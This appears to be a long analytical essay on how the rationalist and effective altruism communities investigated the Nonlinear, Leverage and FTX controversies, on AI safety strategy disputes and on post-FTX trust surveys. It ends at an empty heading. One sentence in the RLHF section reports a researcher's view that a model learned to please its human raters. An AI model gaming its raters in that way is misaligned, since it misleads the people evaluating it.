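Unlike Pace, who had come to the Nonlinear dispute as a stranger, plex had known both of the accused for years and felt harmed by them. The post drew on plex's own memories, some of them nearly a decade old, along with screenshots of chats, passages from accounts that others had already published, and a count of people plex knew whose crises the accused seemed to have caused. Plex left most of those people unnamed. A recent case involving a friend had prompted the post, but plex admitted not knowing exactly what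 had happened in it.

Plex also warned readers that many of the sources had come to sound unstable, and claimed that the accused had caused this deliberately to discredit the sources. Mistreated people often do make poor witnesses, but this argument makes the accusation very hard to test, because calm and confused testimony would both count in its favour.

Several commenters described their own experiences with the two accused people. One had lived with the accused woman for a few months in 2024 and found it somewhat destabilising. They also thought that calling her a dangerous manipulator had made things worse, and asked people to discuss her in more ordinary terms. Another said their friends had removed her from their social circle. A third had met the accused man at a party and found him neither insightful nor manipulative.

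Others objected that the post was vague. One asked twice for something specific that the man had done. Another wanted to know how much of the harm plex attributed to each of the two, since the post had counted it jointly. A reader corrected a passage implying that one of the accused had bullied an online group into lifting a ban, when the attempt seemed to have failed. When someone asked whether it was more important to dissect people's wording or to protect the vulnerable, a commenter answered that clear discussion of possibly harmful people was plausibly good for the vulnerable too.

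Neither of the accused seems to have replied in the discussion. Plex had tried to raise concerns with one of them in 2017 and been rebuffed, but the post doesn't mention asking either for a response before publication. LessWrong's moderators appear to have left the post up without taking a position on its claims.

Event organisers had acted against the man long before. According to one commenter, a Berkeley community space called REACH banned him in late 2018 or early 2019. A member of Lightcone's staff wrote that he had been unwelcome at Lightcone's own events since about 2021. This puzzled a reader who had met him in 2025 at an after-party at Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference centre. The staff explained that groups renting Lighthaven set their own rules, and that the bar for banning someone from the building altogether is much higher. Another commenter thought this was a mistake, because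 people who saw him there would assume he was in good standing. Lightcone replied that nobody should infer that from a person's presence, since Sam Altman had been there too. That is a fair point about a rented venue, but a newcomer at a party cannot tell who set the rules for admission.

### What makes such an inquiry reliable

In 2022 a panel of rationalist community members investigated a meetup organiser accused of misconduct, after Habryka and his wife had banned him from an event. One of the panel's principles was that anyone accused should promptly hear the accusations and be able to give their side, present evidence and propose witnesses. Organisers could take emergency measures first if the allegations were serious and credible. The panel found some allegations substantiated and, at the man's request, did not repeat the others in its report. Habryka doubted that the panel's members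 would apply the principle to Nonlinear, but the member TracingWoodgrains asked stood by it.

By that standard Pace did poorly, though much better than plex. He gave the founders one long conversation, published a summary they accepted, and later added links to their replies at the top of the post. Spartz had asked for this because the founders' comments were getting buried and readers thought the post settled the matter. But the founders couldn't propose witnesses or correct most errors before publication.

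Pace's corroboration was also stronger. Two people who had worked together gave similar accounts, outsiders confirmed parts of them, and Pace could ask for bank records. He told readers that he had searched for negative information, so they should ask how bad the worst credible stories about any organisation would look. That is sound advice, but it is hard to follow without knowing what a six-month search of an ordinary workplace would find. Becker added in *Why include Drew?* that Pace also had reason to leave out bad stories with weak evidence, so the selection worked in both directions. Pace confirmed that he had omitted some for being third-hand or private. In plex's case, the corroboration came mostly after publication, from people who had already read the accusation, so it is weaker evidence.

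In both inquiries, the investigator also acted as judge. Pace gathered the evidence, decided that Alice and Chloe were credible and recommended that professional communities exclude the founders. Plex was also a witness. Habryka defended the Nonlinear post as a way to make circulating evidence public so that people could refute it, but TracingWoodgrains found that hard to reconcile with Pace's prediction that Nonlinear would probably "chew up and spit out" more young effective altruists. Pace could have published the accounts and left the recommendation to someone else, such as a panel like the one in 2022. A commenter on his closing notes proposed a permanent "Rationalist/EA Court", but other readers objected that the people it was meant to catch might take it over, as had happened to similar institutions. A temporary panel is harder to take over, though someone still has to choose its members.

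### Warnings and lasting damage

Supporters of these posts argue that nobody else will warn newcomers. Pace wrote that the movement has no reliable defence against people who exploit young idealists, and told readers not to assume there was "a lifeguard on duty" just because he had acted once. He did not want to repeat the work, but suggested that Lightcone might continue it for around $800,000 a year. Several people he interviewed had had ethical concerns about Nonlinear for some time but had not known what to do, and were relieved to tell someone.

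Critics reply that an accusation does damage that later corrections can't undo. *Nonlinear (org)*, edited by Zerner (2023), lists Pace's post at 323 points from readers' votes on LessWrong and Nonlinear's reply at 104. Votes measure approval as well as attention, so the gap may partly reflect how readers judged the two cases. TracingWoodgrains's critique did better than the reply, with 188 points on LessWrong and, according to a mirror of the post, about 350 on the EA Forum. Some correction evidently reached readers, three months late. Geoffrey Miller, a longtime participant in these communities, had urged readers in September to hold Pace to the standards of professional journalism. Most who responded rejected this, some because they distrusted journalists and others because they thought the standard would stop anyone from doing such thankless work.

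The disagreement is partly about how sure someone should be before repeating an accusation. Pace said he was more likely than others to say publicly that he gave a terrible accusation a 25% chance of being true, rather than wait until he was 90% sure. That might be useful among friends who update their beliefs carefully, but the public will remember the accusation more easily than the number, and three out of four such accusations would be false.

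But the damage to Nonlinear began before Pace's post. Woods wrote that for a year and a half people had treated the founders like lepers and disinvited them from events because of rumours. The post was the first detailed version of the accusations that the founders could answer in public. So the case for publishing is stronger than the critics allow, and it also supports letting the accused answer properly. An accurate post in late September would have served a newcomer considering a job at Nonlinear better than the 7 September post, which had errors in its most shocking passages.

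### Who knew, and why the warnings didn't spread

Quite a few people knew about the complaints before Pace published. According to TracingWoodgrains, Alice and Chloe began telling people in the movement about their experiences in mid-2022, including CEA, which they asked not to inform Nonlinear. CEA discussed a public post with them, but they were unwilling to write one. It later declined to invite Nonlinear to present at its conferences. An anonymous EA Forum post in November 2022 repeated vague rumours. CEA's restriction affected Nonlinear's standing, but a job applicant would have learned nothing from it, and it gave the founders no allegations to rebut.

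Each person had a decent reason for keeping quiet. The former employees were afraid, their friends had promised confidentiality, and Pace twice withheld a short warning because someone close to the two asked him to. Four interviewees would speak to him only if he didn't pass what they said to CEA's community health team, and some of them thought sharing information would hurt their chances of funding. He concluded that the team was more like an "institutionalized whisper network" than a police force, and that it might be better to disband it than to let people think it would protect them. A member of the team, commenting on *Notes on an investigation*, the EA Forum version of his closing notes, agreed that its role was not always clear and apologised for the difficulties this caused.

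Unlike the dispute over the vegan food, these questions concern a collective failure, much like the questions about who in EA had heard of Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda. One person could make some progress on them because the group was small and many witnesses were willing to talk in confidence. Plex's post also raised them by claiming that social or legal pressure had suppressed at least two reports about one of the accused. The comments contained a simpler explanation for at least some of the silence. The reader who met him at Lighthaven hadn't known that organisers had excluded him, and said they would have told someone if they had.

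A commenter on Pace's first post about Nonlinear wrote that the community encouraged experiments with loose boundaries between work and private life, then blamed individuals whenever one failed. The commenter thought others were wrong to focus on bad character and attributed the failure to "bad engineering" instead. They suggested that anyone who would not have objected to the arrangement before it collapsed should start by asking why.

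## Interview studies that look for common causes

At Nonlinear and Leverage, people lived with their colleagues and relied on their employer for much more than pay. Some writers have asked why groups like these keep appearing among rationalists. Others have asked why the AI safety field may have helped speed up the dangerous technology it set out to make safe. Both kinds of writer compare many cases or opinions to look for a shared cause, and they rarely try to establish exactly who did what.

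### Brennan's explanation

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some of the groups seem to have done no harm. The essay is mostly about Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members built a metaphysical system out of a roleplaying game. Brennan describes the camp's leader, Brent Dill, as an alleged rapist.

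Brennan thinks the trouble starts with what Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise. Readers come away believing that there is an art of thinking better, and that mastering it will make them happy and successful and let them help shape humanity's future. Some join the rationalist community hoping that a trustworthy authority will perfect their minds and give them a part in a grand plan. Instead they find fallible people whose techniques can mostly be learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

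The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, whether mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off. People with nowhere else to go are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Brennan doubts that vulnerability alone explains the bad outcomes, though. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he came to Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and living there helped him learn to program and become more stable.

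Brennan puts more weight on beliefs. Most of the interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs themselves did the damage, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat doctrine as an excuse for control that really comes from threats, lost sleep or isolation. Dill taught that people were selfish and constantly deceived themselves and others. One interviewee thought this had done more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Rationalists also admire people who act on their conclusions even when that means breaking rules. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists distrust the usual authorities but still let other people do their thinking for them.

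Dill also persuaded followers that he was a genius held back only by depression, so almost any sacrifice would be worthwhile if it cured him. Fear of AI can have a similar effect on people who expect human extinction and lack the skills to help prevent it. They will try nearly anything that might remove what holds them back, including endless psychological self-examination.

Brennan is most confident that those sessions were dangerous. One interviewee described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let one's comrades down. Groups that built a large dome, learned to program or launched a cryptocurrency could see whether they were succeeding, and they mostly stayed functional. Isolation made the conversations worse. When a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to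 the objector. The wider community sometimes added to this isolation by making members of unpopular groups justify themselves at parties until they stopped coming.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are Brennan's most dramatic example of the power of ideas, though the evidence about them is the weakest. They believed, based on an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice), that a person should always escalate when threatened. Zizians stabbed their landlord with a katana and got into a shootout with police. Brennan is convinced that this belief led them to do so, and they had argued for it coherently long before anyone turned violent.

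Maximilian Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz, after whom the group is named, beyond reading her blog. Police later arrested him for allegedly murdering Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several Zizians. The accusation was still unproven when Brennan's essay appeared in August 2025. If it is true, it suggests that someone can adopt a group's ideas without living under its control. It wouldn't show that the ideas caused the killing, since many people read strange blogs without hurting anyone.

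The Zizians have no former members to interview, and current members tend to cut themselves off from old friends, so Brennan admits that any account of what goes on inside the group is speculative. One interviewee described how inward-looking groups go wrong but didn't think the Zizians fitted the pattern, though Brennan mostly thinks they do. Trial evidence of what the defendants wrote and said to one another would be a better guide to their motives than guesses by people they had stopped talking to.

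### Groups that did not go wrong

Someone who studies only failed groups can't tell which of their features mattered, because healthy groups may have had the same ones. Brennan partly addresses this by also describing Benton House, CFAR and the more functional teams inside Leverage. These groups are good comparisons because their members had read the same things and often shared the same fears about AI. They suggest that the Sequences alone don't ruin a group, and they support the warning about marathon conversations. CFAR, for example, mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each.

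The comparison is informal, though. Brennan and the interviewees already knew which groups had gone wrong when they discussed daily life in them, and interviewees would probably remember an argument about a chip more vividly if the group had hurt them. The conversations may also be partly a result of the groups' problems, because people in a group full of conflict will spend more time discussing it.

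One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan doesn't give the counts needed to test this. Someone would have to define dysfunction in advance, count all the rationalist group houses, camps and small organisations and the dysfunctional ones among them, and do the same for a comparable population, perhaps other young people in the Bay Area who live with colleagues or join self-improvement groups.

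With the counts, researchers could also judge how seriously to take a warning sign. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 300 such groups and six went badly wrong, five of them after marathon conversations about their members' psychology. If 50 of the other 294 also held such conversations, about 9% of the groups that held them went wrong, compared with 0.4% of the rest. People would be right to worry about the conversations, but roughly nine in ten of the groups that held them would be harmless. Brennan similarly has the impression that most groups of this sort are just a waste of time, possibly a fun one.

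Most of Brennan's advice is sensible whatever the true rate. Brennan advises individuals to have friends outside the community, keep work, housing and therapy separate, and do things whose success they can measure from outside. They should also distrust long chains of reasoning, especially any that would justify hurting people. Anyone who insisted on keeping work, housing and therapy separate would have turned down both Leverage and Nonlinear. But that rule is hardest to follow for people with the fewest options, since a newcomer who can't afford rent will struggle to refuse a job that comes with a room.

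The advice for the community partly addresses this. Brennan wants rationalists to stay friends with people in troubled groups without making them defend the group, to consider offering newcomers more support, and to be honest with them about their chances of a job in AI safety. Brennan also suggests teaching "ethical injunctions", things people should never do even when they have a really good argument for them.

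### Seventeen opinions on AI safety's mistakes

EuanMcLean (2024), in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, summarised interviews with 17 experts about the wider AI safety field. The interviews covered the subject broadly, including how an AI catastrophe might happen and what could prevent it, and one question was whether the community had made any big mistakes. The questions changed gradually in response to participants' feedback, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, which covers the same interviews.

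The interviewees were not a representative sample, and some had taken part in the decisions they criticised. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and Richard Ngo had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies. The table shows how many people raised each complaint. Those who didn't raise a complaint may have agreed with it, disagreed or not thought of it.

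| Complaint | Raised by | Contrary view from an interviewee |
|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract arguments | 9 | Evan Hubinger: theory was the best work available before there were capable models to test |
| Too insular | 8 | None reported |
| Poor public messaging | 6 | They disagreed with one another: four found some voices too extreme, while David Krueger thought the field too timid |
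| The leading AI companies probably shouldn't exist | 5 | Jamie Bernardi: OpenAI may have done good overall by bringing AI to public attention |
| Too much deference to a few thinkers | 4 | None reported |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 | One interviewee favoured a pause |
| Neglect of the public and of government | 3 | None reported |

One reader noticed that the list combined the complaints of two groups, each criticizing the other's approach. Some interviewees wanted a field that was more empirical, more moderate and better connected to academia, and others wanted one that confronted the companies and appealed to the public. A commission could not have adopted both sets of recommendations. The interviews are better evidence that the field agreed little on strategy than of which strategy was wrong.

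Later reviewers have disagreed about the same things. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most politicians and ordinary people have never heard the case that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, while policy groups worry about respectability as though these people had heard it and needed persuading. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also favours reaching the public, but argues almost the reverse, that the field raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action.

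Daniel Filan illustrated the complaint about the companies by telling EuanMcLean that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

### Closing the Lightcone offices

Lightcone Infrastructure acted on doubts like Filan's when it decided to close its Berkeley office. It had opened the office in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes, and some 500 to 600 people used it. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explain the decision in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and staff time brought the total to roughly $1.4 million a year.

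Pace had interviewed the leaders of three organisations based at the office and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each. He mainly asked how closure would affect them and how the community was working out, and their answers left him more hopeful about building something similar. Habryka made the argument for closing. He reasoned that the office was valuable only if the people it helped were roughly on course to solve important problems, and he no longer trusted that they were.

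Habryka thought FTX was unusual in its scale but less so in its causes, which included a loose attitude to honesty and plans justified by naive calculations of their consequences. He also thought the community had helped to found all three leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that its warnings about AI had made people more eager to race to build it. Pace complained that many newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. He said that over the previous year he had nonetheless let people in largely because they or their organisations were in good standing in EA circles.

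Habryka wrote most of his list in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, so it wasn't just hindsight about the fraud. Unlike most reviewers, he also examined his own motives. He suspected he felt alienated because his social world had become more professional, and noted that people in that position often invent clever reasons for preferring the old ways.

The office closed in March 2023. When a reader later asked why Lightcone had then put its effort into Lighthaven, its conference centre, someone from Lightcone replied that it had drawn specific lessons from the office and built something quite different. Lighthaven charges for most things, which discourages flattery, and it hosts events for a wider public. Ten to twenty people are based there, compared with more than a hundred who had access to the old office.

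Habryka thought the office was likely enough to have done harm that he couldn't justify the money and effort, but he didn't claim to know, and nobody proved it. A funder can reasonably stop paying for that reason, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone who had worked there.

### The charge that safety research sped up AI

In the LessWrong series *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) makes the most detailed case that the field produced the opposite of what it intended. He says the plan was to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to) faster than AI's general capabilities. He thinks some alignment researchers did a great deal for capabilities and little for alignment, and gained power by doing so.

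Ngo blames funding as well as research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, and gave MIRI $3.75 million. Donors had pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, so the $30 million looked like about 3% of the total, and Open Philanthropy expected to have only a little influence at the margin. Ngo cites a press report that OpenAI received only $133 million of the pledges, in which case Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of its charitable funding and was one of its main backers.

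The second part of *What just happened?* goes through the companies one by one. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They saw it as a step towards supervising more powerful systems. Several safety-minded researchers joined WebGPT, a project to let a model look things up online, partly because it might make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

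By 2020 Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to a history Ngo quotes, he persuaded colleagues there that they were falling behind on language models. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose AI assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could align it.

His evidence comes from published papers, books by journalists and his own memories of DeepMind and OpenAI. He names many people and hadn't shown most of them the text, but he invited corrections and retracted a claim about Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when readers produced contrary evidence. He also admits that he once voted down a post criticising the field's silence about the companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, and calls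 it the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. He acknowledges that this could look self-serving. An early contributor to that field commented that it was extremely fun but had little to do with aligning the AI systems companies are building now.

### The case for the laboratories

Readers gave Ngo several good answers. One pointed out that many people think the world is better off with Anthropic in it, because it has done more good safety research than whichever company would have taken its place, and because it is a leading developer that worries about AI seizing control and would probably support a pause. Ngo replied that a company convinced of its own altruism will always conclude that falling behind would be bad for the world, so it will keep putting off any major sacrifice. He said he would feel better about Anthropic if it had made a scientific breakthrough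 in alignment.

Another reader doubted there had been any mistake. They argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably have led some people to race towards it. If no available strategy would have done much better, they thought, the outcome was due to bad luck or bad odds. A third reader thought Christiano and Amodei's view of how AI would develop had proved more accurate than anyone else's. Ngo largely accepts that they predicted well, but doesn't think good predictions justify what they then did.

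The most common defence from Christiano and others was that early progress makes later progress slower and safer. If researchers hold back, easy improvements pile up in an "overhang", and when somebody finally makes them all at once, progress will be sudden and hard to control. Christiano thought it would be significantly better for the first transformative models to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a cheap first model could be followed quickly by much larger ones.

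Ngo objects that doing work earlier usually leaves time for more work later, and that AI investment has since grown enormously. AI investment accounted for 39% of real American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. This weakens the overhang argument, though a defender could claim, with no way to check it, that investment would have grown even more abruptly without the early spending.

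Irving, who later joined the UK government's AI Security Institute, took a position between the two. He wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweighed the risks were correct in many cases, but they still made him uneasy.

### What nobody can observe

An investigator who suspects a trustee of misconduct can ask whether he sent a message and whether a rule forbade it. Investigating a suspected strategic error requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody could have witnessed the alternative, and people can dispute every step of the comparison.

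Even the narrow question of how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT is hard to settle. Christiano has argued that it mattered little, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers with an OpenAI result in which people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one with more than 100 times as many parameters that had learned from examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, replied that the small model had probably learned to please the people rating it, which makes the result less impressive. The effect of OpenAI's safety team on the years after 2017 is harder to settle, because no experiment can rerun those years without the team.

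Alternatives also look better when nobody has tried them. Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, pointed out that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and suspected that it still planned to in 2016. Ngo questioned the date and added that MIRI intended to solve the theory first, so a failure would have done little damage. That is a fair point, but more money and pressure might have changed MIRI's plans too.

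Reviewers notice researchers who sped up AI development and miss those who held back. A member of ACS, a small research group, wrote that at a retreat in early 2023 the group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to reason before answering. The group published none of this and moved on to other work. It later struggled to keep staff and win funding. The member wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." If reviewers reward only visible integrity, they will mostly praise people who joined a powerful company and then left it.

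Sometimes the outcome would have been the same without any one of the contributors. If OpenAI and DeepMind would each have built large language models without the other, each can truthfully say that it made little difference. Ngo thinks both are responsible for taking part, which seems ethically right. In such cases, a reviewer who looks only for a decisive contribution may find none, although everyone helped.

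Ngo tries to avoid the problem by judging people on whether they achieved their own stated aims, and whether they admit it when they don't, rather than claiming that faster AI has been bad for the world. He suggests that they state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when one turns out false or they change their minds. If Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to push the frontier, others could have responded when it did. Strategies would be much easier to review if reviewers could compare them with a written record.

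Voluntary pledges to pause were written records of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, treats that promise as lost and asks what could have worked better. It notes that the three leading companies had made commitments that didn't match. OpenAI's charter promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success, while Google DeepMind's framework let it consider whether rivals had already released similar models. Under a common pledge, every signatory would have used the same independently run tests and stopped training much more capable models once any model crossed an agreed threshold.

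The author isn't sure the companies would ever have signed a pact. Staff and outsiders had won few of their battles with OpenAI's leadership, and the leading companies' advantage was fragile. In July 2024, a Meta model that anyone could download was one point behind Anthropic's best on a leading index of capabilities, so a pact among three companies would soon have had to include others. The author also questions Ngo's view that the field underestimated its own power. If a demand needs the support of half a company's staff to succeed, and only 5% back it, recruiting allies may matter more than taking a stand. The author concludes that trusting Anthropic might have been a mistake if there had been a different plan, but they couldn't find one.

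## What reviews do to participants and to trust

It is hard to say whether the AI safety field should have trusted Anthropic, but researchers have measured how much effective altruists trust their own leaders. Rethink Priorities was already running its regular survey of the movement when FTX collapsed. In December 2022 it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis, and it has repeated some of them since.

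### What members told the researchers

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 1,312 people answered the new questions. They rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, and also gave the rating they thought they would have given at the start of November, before the crash. Their current ratings were 0.54 points lower on average. Of the respondents, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, not counting FTX and Alameda employees. The crisis had given 58% concerns about organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, compared with 25% who had concerns about EA's principles.

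Among respondents, 47% agreed and 37% disagreed that the community should spend significant time reflecting on the crisis and responding to it, even at the expense of other priorities. This is the nearest thing to a community vote on reviewing FTX, though the wording covers anything from a formal inquiry to a few months of forum posts.

The researchers called the fall in satisfaction significant but small. A reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* thought it very large for such a scale, and found the loss of trust in leaders alarming. The fall in satisfaction was noticeable but not a collapse. It was 0.54, about a third of the standard deviation in the *EA Survey 2022* (1.66), which would move a member from the exact middle to roughly 37th from the bottom out of every hundred.

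It also depends on people's memories of how they felt a month earlier. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, give a reason to be wary of such memories. They surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and matched some of them to their answers from a year before. Those people had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average soon after the crash, but later remembered it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more had come out about FTX and they felt worse.

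| Survey | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 | Two years before the crash |
| 2022, all answers | 7.16 | Mixes answers from before and after the crash |
| Late 2022, after the crash | 6.99 | The most engaged members tend to answer early |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 | Small sample, partly recruited on the EA Forum |
| 2024 | 7.11 | Newer members are more satisfied, which may hide losses among older ones |

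The 2024 average was not significantly different from the 2022 one, so satisfaction seems to have mostly recovered. But people who had joined in 2024 gave an average of 7.55, while those who had joined before 2010 gave 6.25. If disillusioned members leave and newcomers who never knew Bankman-Fried replace them, the average can recover without anyone regaining trust. Long-standing members were already less satisfied before FTX, so the gap alone doesn't show lasting damage. The surveys can't show how much of the recovery came from this turnover, because they don't reach the people who left.

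Behaviour changed more than ratings did. A member who compiled public figures about a year after the crash found that the rate of new Giving What We Can pledges had fallen by about 70%. The movement's newsletter, which had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month, was losing about 150. Some of this was probably due to less money for outreach, since FTX's founder had been paying for it. In the follow-up survey, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said they had become more engaged. The most common change in behaviour, reported by 31%, was to keep promoting EA's projects and ideas without calling them EA.

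### The scandal or the response to it

None of this separates the effect of the scandal from the effect of how the movement reviewed it. The December 2022 questions were asked before any review had finished and before *Time* reported the warnings about Bankman-Fried. The follow-up came after a year of other bad news, including the Cotton-Barratt and Nonlinear cases. It opened in the same month that Effective Ventures (EV) announced the single finding from its Mintz investigation, and one day before Nonlinear published its reply to Ben Pace. People who answered in the last week may have been reacting to news that first-week respondents hadn't heard.

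The written answers are a little more helpful. Three-quarters of respondents gave reasons why they might be dissatisfied. Of these, 20% mentioned leadership as a very important reason and 18% mentioned scandals, including 13% who mentioned FTX and 1% who mentioned Nonlinear. Some respondents also objected to how leaders had handled a scandal, citing poor communication or a lack of institutional change. But Moss and colleagues counted these complaints together with complaints about the events, and put other complaints about accountability and transparency under leadership. The published figures therefore don't show how many people objected more to the handling of a scandal than to the scandal itself.

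The differences between organisations are weak evidence that admitting mistakes preserves trust. Trust in 80,000 Hours, which had publicly regretted promoting Bankman-Fried, fell too little over the year for the researchers to be sure it had fallen at all. CEA, which listed no FTX mistake of its own, did lose trust, as did Open Philanthropy. But CEA was already the least trusted of the three in 2022, and its community health team had since drawn criticism over Cotton-Barratt.

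A better test would be an experiment in which Rethink Priorities showed a random half of its survey respondents the published summary of a review, then asked everyone how much they trust the organisation concerned. Any difference between the two groups larger than chance would be the effect of reading the summary. Adding this to the existing survey would cost very little. The experiment would miss the slower effects of a review, such as changed rules, but it would test the common fear that admitting faults destroys trust.

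In the same survey, 41% agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership and 22% disagreed. One of the researchers later gave this result little weight, because the question was somewhat leading and dissatisfied people might agree with any criticism. The survey also found that 46% agreed the community should change more than it already had in response to FTX, while 26% disagreed.

### People who speak up

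The evidence on how reviews affect witnesses consists of a few personal accounts, nearly all by people who chose to write something. Anyone who found the idea of writing unbearable is missing, so the accounts may understate the harm.

Rebecca Kagan gave two reasons in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* for not explaining her resignation sooner. Writing about it was "very costly" to her, though she didn't say how, and she didn't expect it to make a difference. Together, these reasons are enough to keep most people quiet, because a witness bears the whole burden of speaking and shares any benefit with thousands of others. Kagan might have accepted that burden if somebody had been ready to use what she said, but in 2023 nobody outside EV's own investigation was collecting testimony.

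The anonymity of Bensinger's source is in some ways more surprising, because this person mostly defended the movement's leaders, saying that practical obstacles had prevented an inquiry and that leaders weren't trying to protect their reputations. The source probably didn't fear retaliation from the leaders, but may have been following legal advice or avoiding a long argument with strangers. JWS, who asked about this in the comments, suggested that the person might just dislike the EA Forum.

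Witnesses on both sides of these disputes have suffered. Nonlinear's founders published private information about the two former employees who had talked to Pace. The anonymous former member who defended Leverage said the hate mail had been the worst part of belonging to it. Payments like those Zoe Curzi and Pace's sources received can compensate witnesses for their time, but they don't protect them from exposure, and critics can use the payments to question the testimony.

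### People who investigate

The burden on Pace is the easiest to measure. He spent 320 hours on the review, or eight full working weeks. He also gave money to his sources, was threatened with a lawsuit and faced months of argument about his methods. He doesn't want to do it again, and he suggested a price of $800,000 a year for Lightcone to continue, which is a fair indication of how unattractive the work had become.

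Reviewing has harmed others in different ways. Laurenson gave up a magazine contract and worried about her future funding, and the effective altruist who corresponded with Leverage's staff lost his motivation. Several other reviewers have stayed anonymous, including the two who wrote the most thorough volunteer accounts of FTX. Anonymity protects them, but readers can't check them for conflicts of interest, and witnesses have less reason to confide in someone whose name they don't know.

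The lawyers at Mintz ran few of these risks. EV paid them, legal privilege covered their work, and they had no friends in the movement to lose. So the investigators who faced the least risk worked for the organisation under investigation, while those who tried to answer to the community did it in their spare time. This partly explains why so few people have done a second investigation.

### People in charge

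Zachary Robinson's October 2024 account of EV's reforms is the main source on how the aftermath affected leaders. He wanted someone else to become chief executive of EV's American charity once he was running CEA, partly because holding both jobs created a conflict of interest. After a long search, EV found nobody with enough knowledge of its situation and enough operations experience, so he kept both jobs.

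He listed the reasons why such positions were hard to fill. EV was closing, so the jobs had no future. The boards had met for an hour twice a week for many months, far more than most charity trustees do. Candidates could not see legally privileged information before accepting, so they didn't know what they were taking on. Once appointed, they would face public criticism, which the EA Forum tended to magnify, and they often wouldn't be able to answer it because the reasons for their decisions were confidential. Robinson said that people had been overwhelmingly kind in private. He was glad he had taken the job, but thought himself unusually resilient.

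He was also describing his own side's difficulties, and EV could have eased some of them. For example, publishing the questions it had put to Mintz would have left its critics less to guess at, but it chose not to. An individual trustee, though, couldn't release privileged material alone and would have been blamed for the silence anyway.

Hiring problems have continued after the legal ones ended. *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026), from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), describes an attempt to build a communications team of seven during 2025. The team began the year with one person and ended it with three, after five hires and three departures. CEA mainly blames fierce competition for a small pool of suitable people, but adds that the damage to EA's reputation, "real and imagined", makes some candidates nervous. One candidate said she had been reluctant to put EA on her CV until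 a satirical post about people who deny being effective altruists embarrassed her into applying. CEA can hardly attribute candidates' nervousness to the lack of an FTX inquiry, since a thorough and damning report might have scared off candidates too.

### Members who waited

Robinson acknowledged that some people had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by some of EA's leaders and institutions. He also accepted that the silence of people with private information had probably made members feel dismissed or suspect leaders of deliberately hiding things. JWS had made a similar point six months earlier, asking whether senior people had any plan for the movement's morale beyond quietly hoping the problem would go away, and writing that the wounds might have faded but hadn't healed.

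Robinson nonetheless argued against a further investigation, partly because he doubted it would restore trust. He thought anyone with new information would have legal or reputational reasons to withhold it. To get it, the investigator would probably have to promise anonymity and leave out details, so readers couldn't judge whether the work had been thorough. Sceptics wouldn't believe an investigator from inside the movement, while members might find an outsider's conclusions crude. He also noticed that some people who wanted an inquiry didn't know how much was already public, so he gathered links to it.

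This is a good argument against expecting one report to satisfy everybody, but it overstates how hard it is to satisfy some people. EV's review of Cotton-Barratt's conduct faced the same constraints, including confidential witnesses and a client with a reputation to protect, and it still described what he had done, where the community health team had failed and what would change. Nobody has measured whether that raised trust in EV, but members at least had something specific to agree or disagree with.

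### Coming back and leaving

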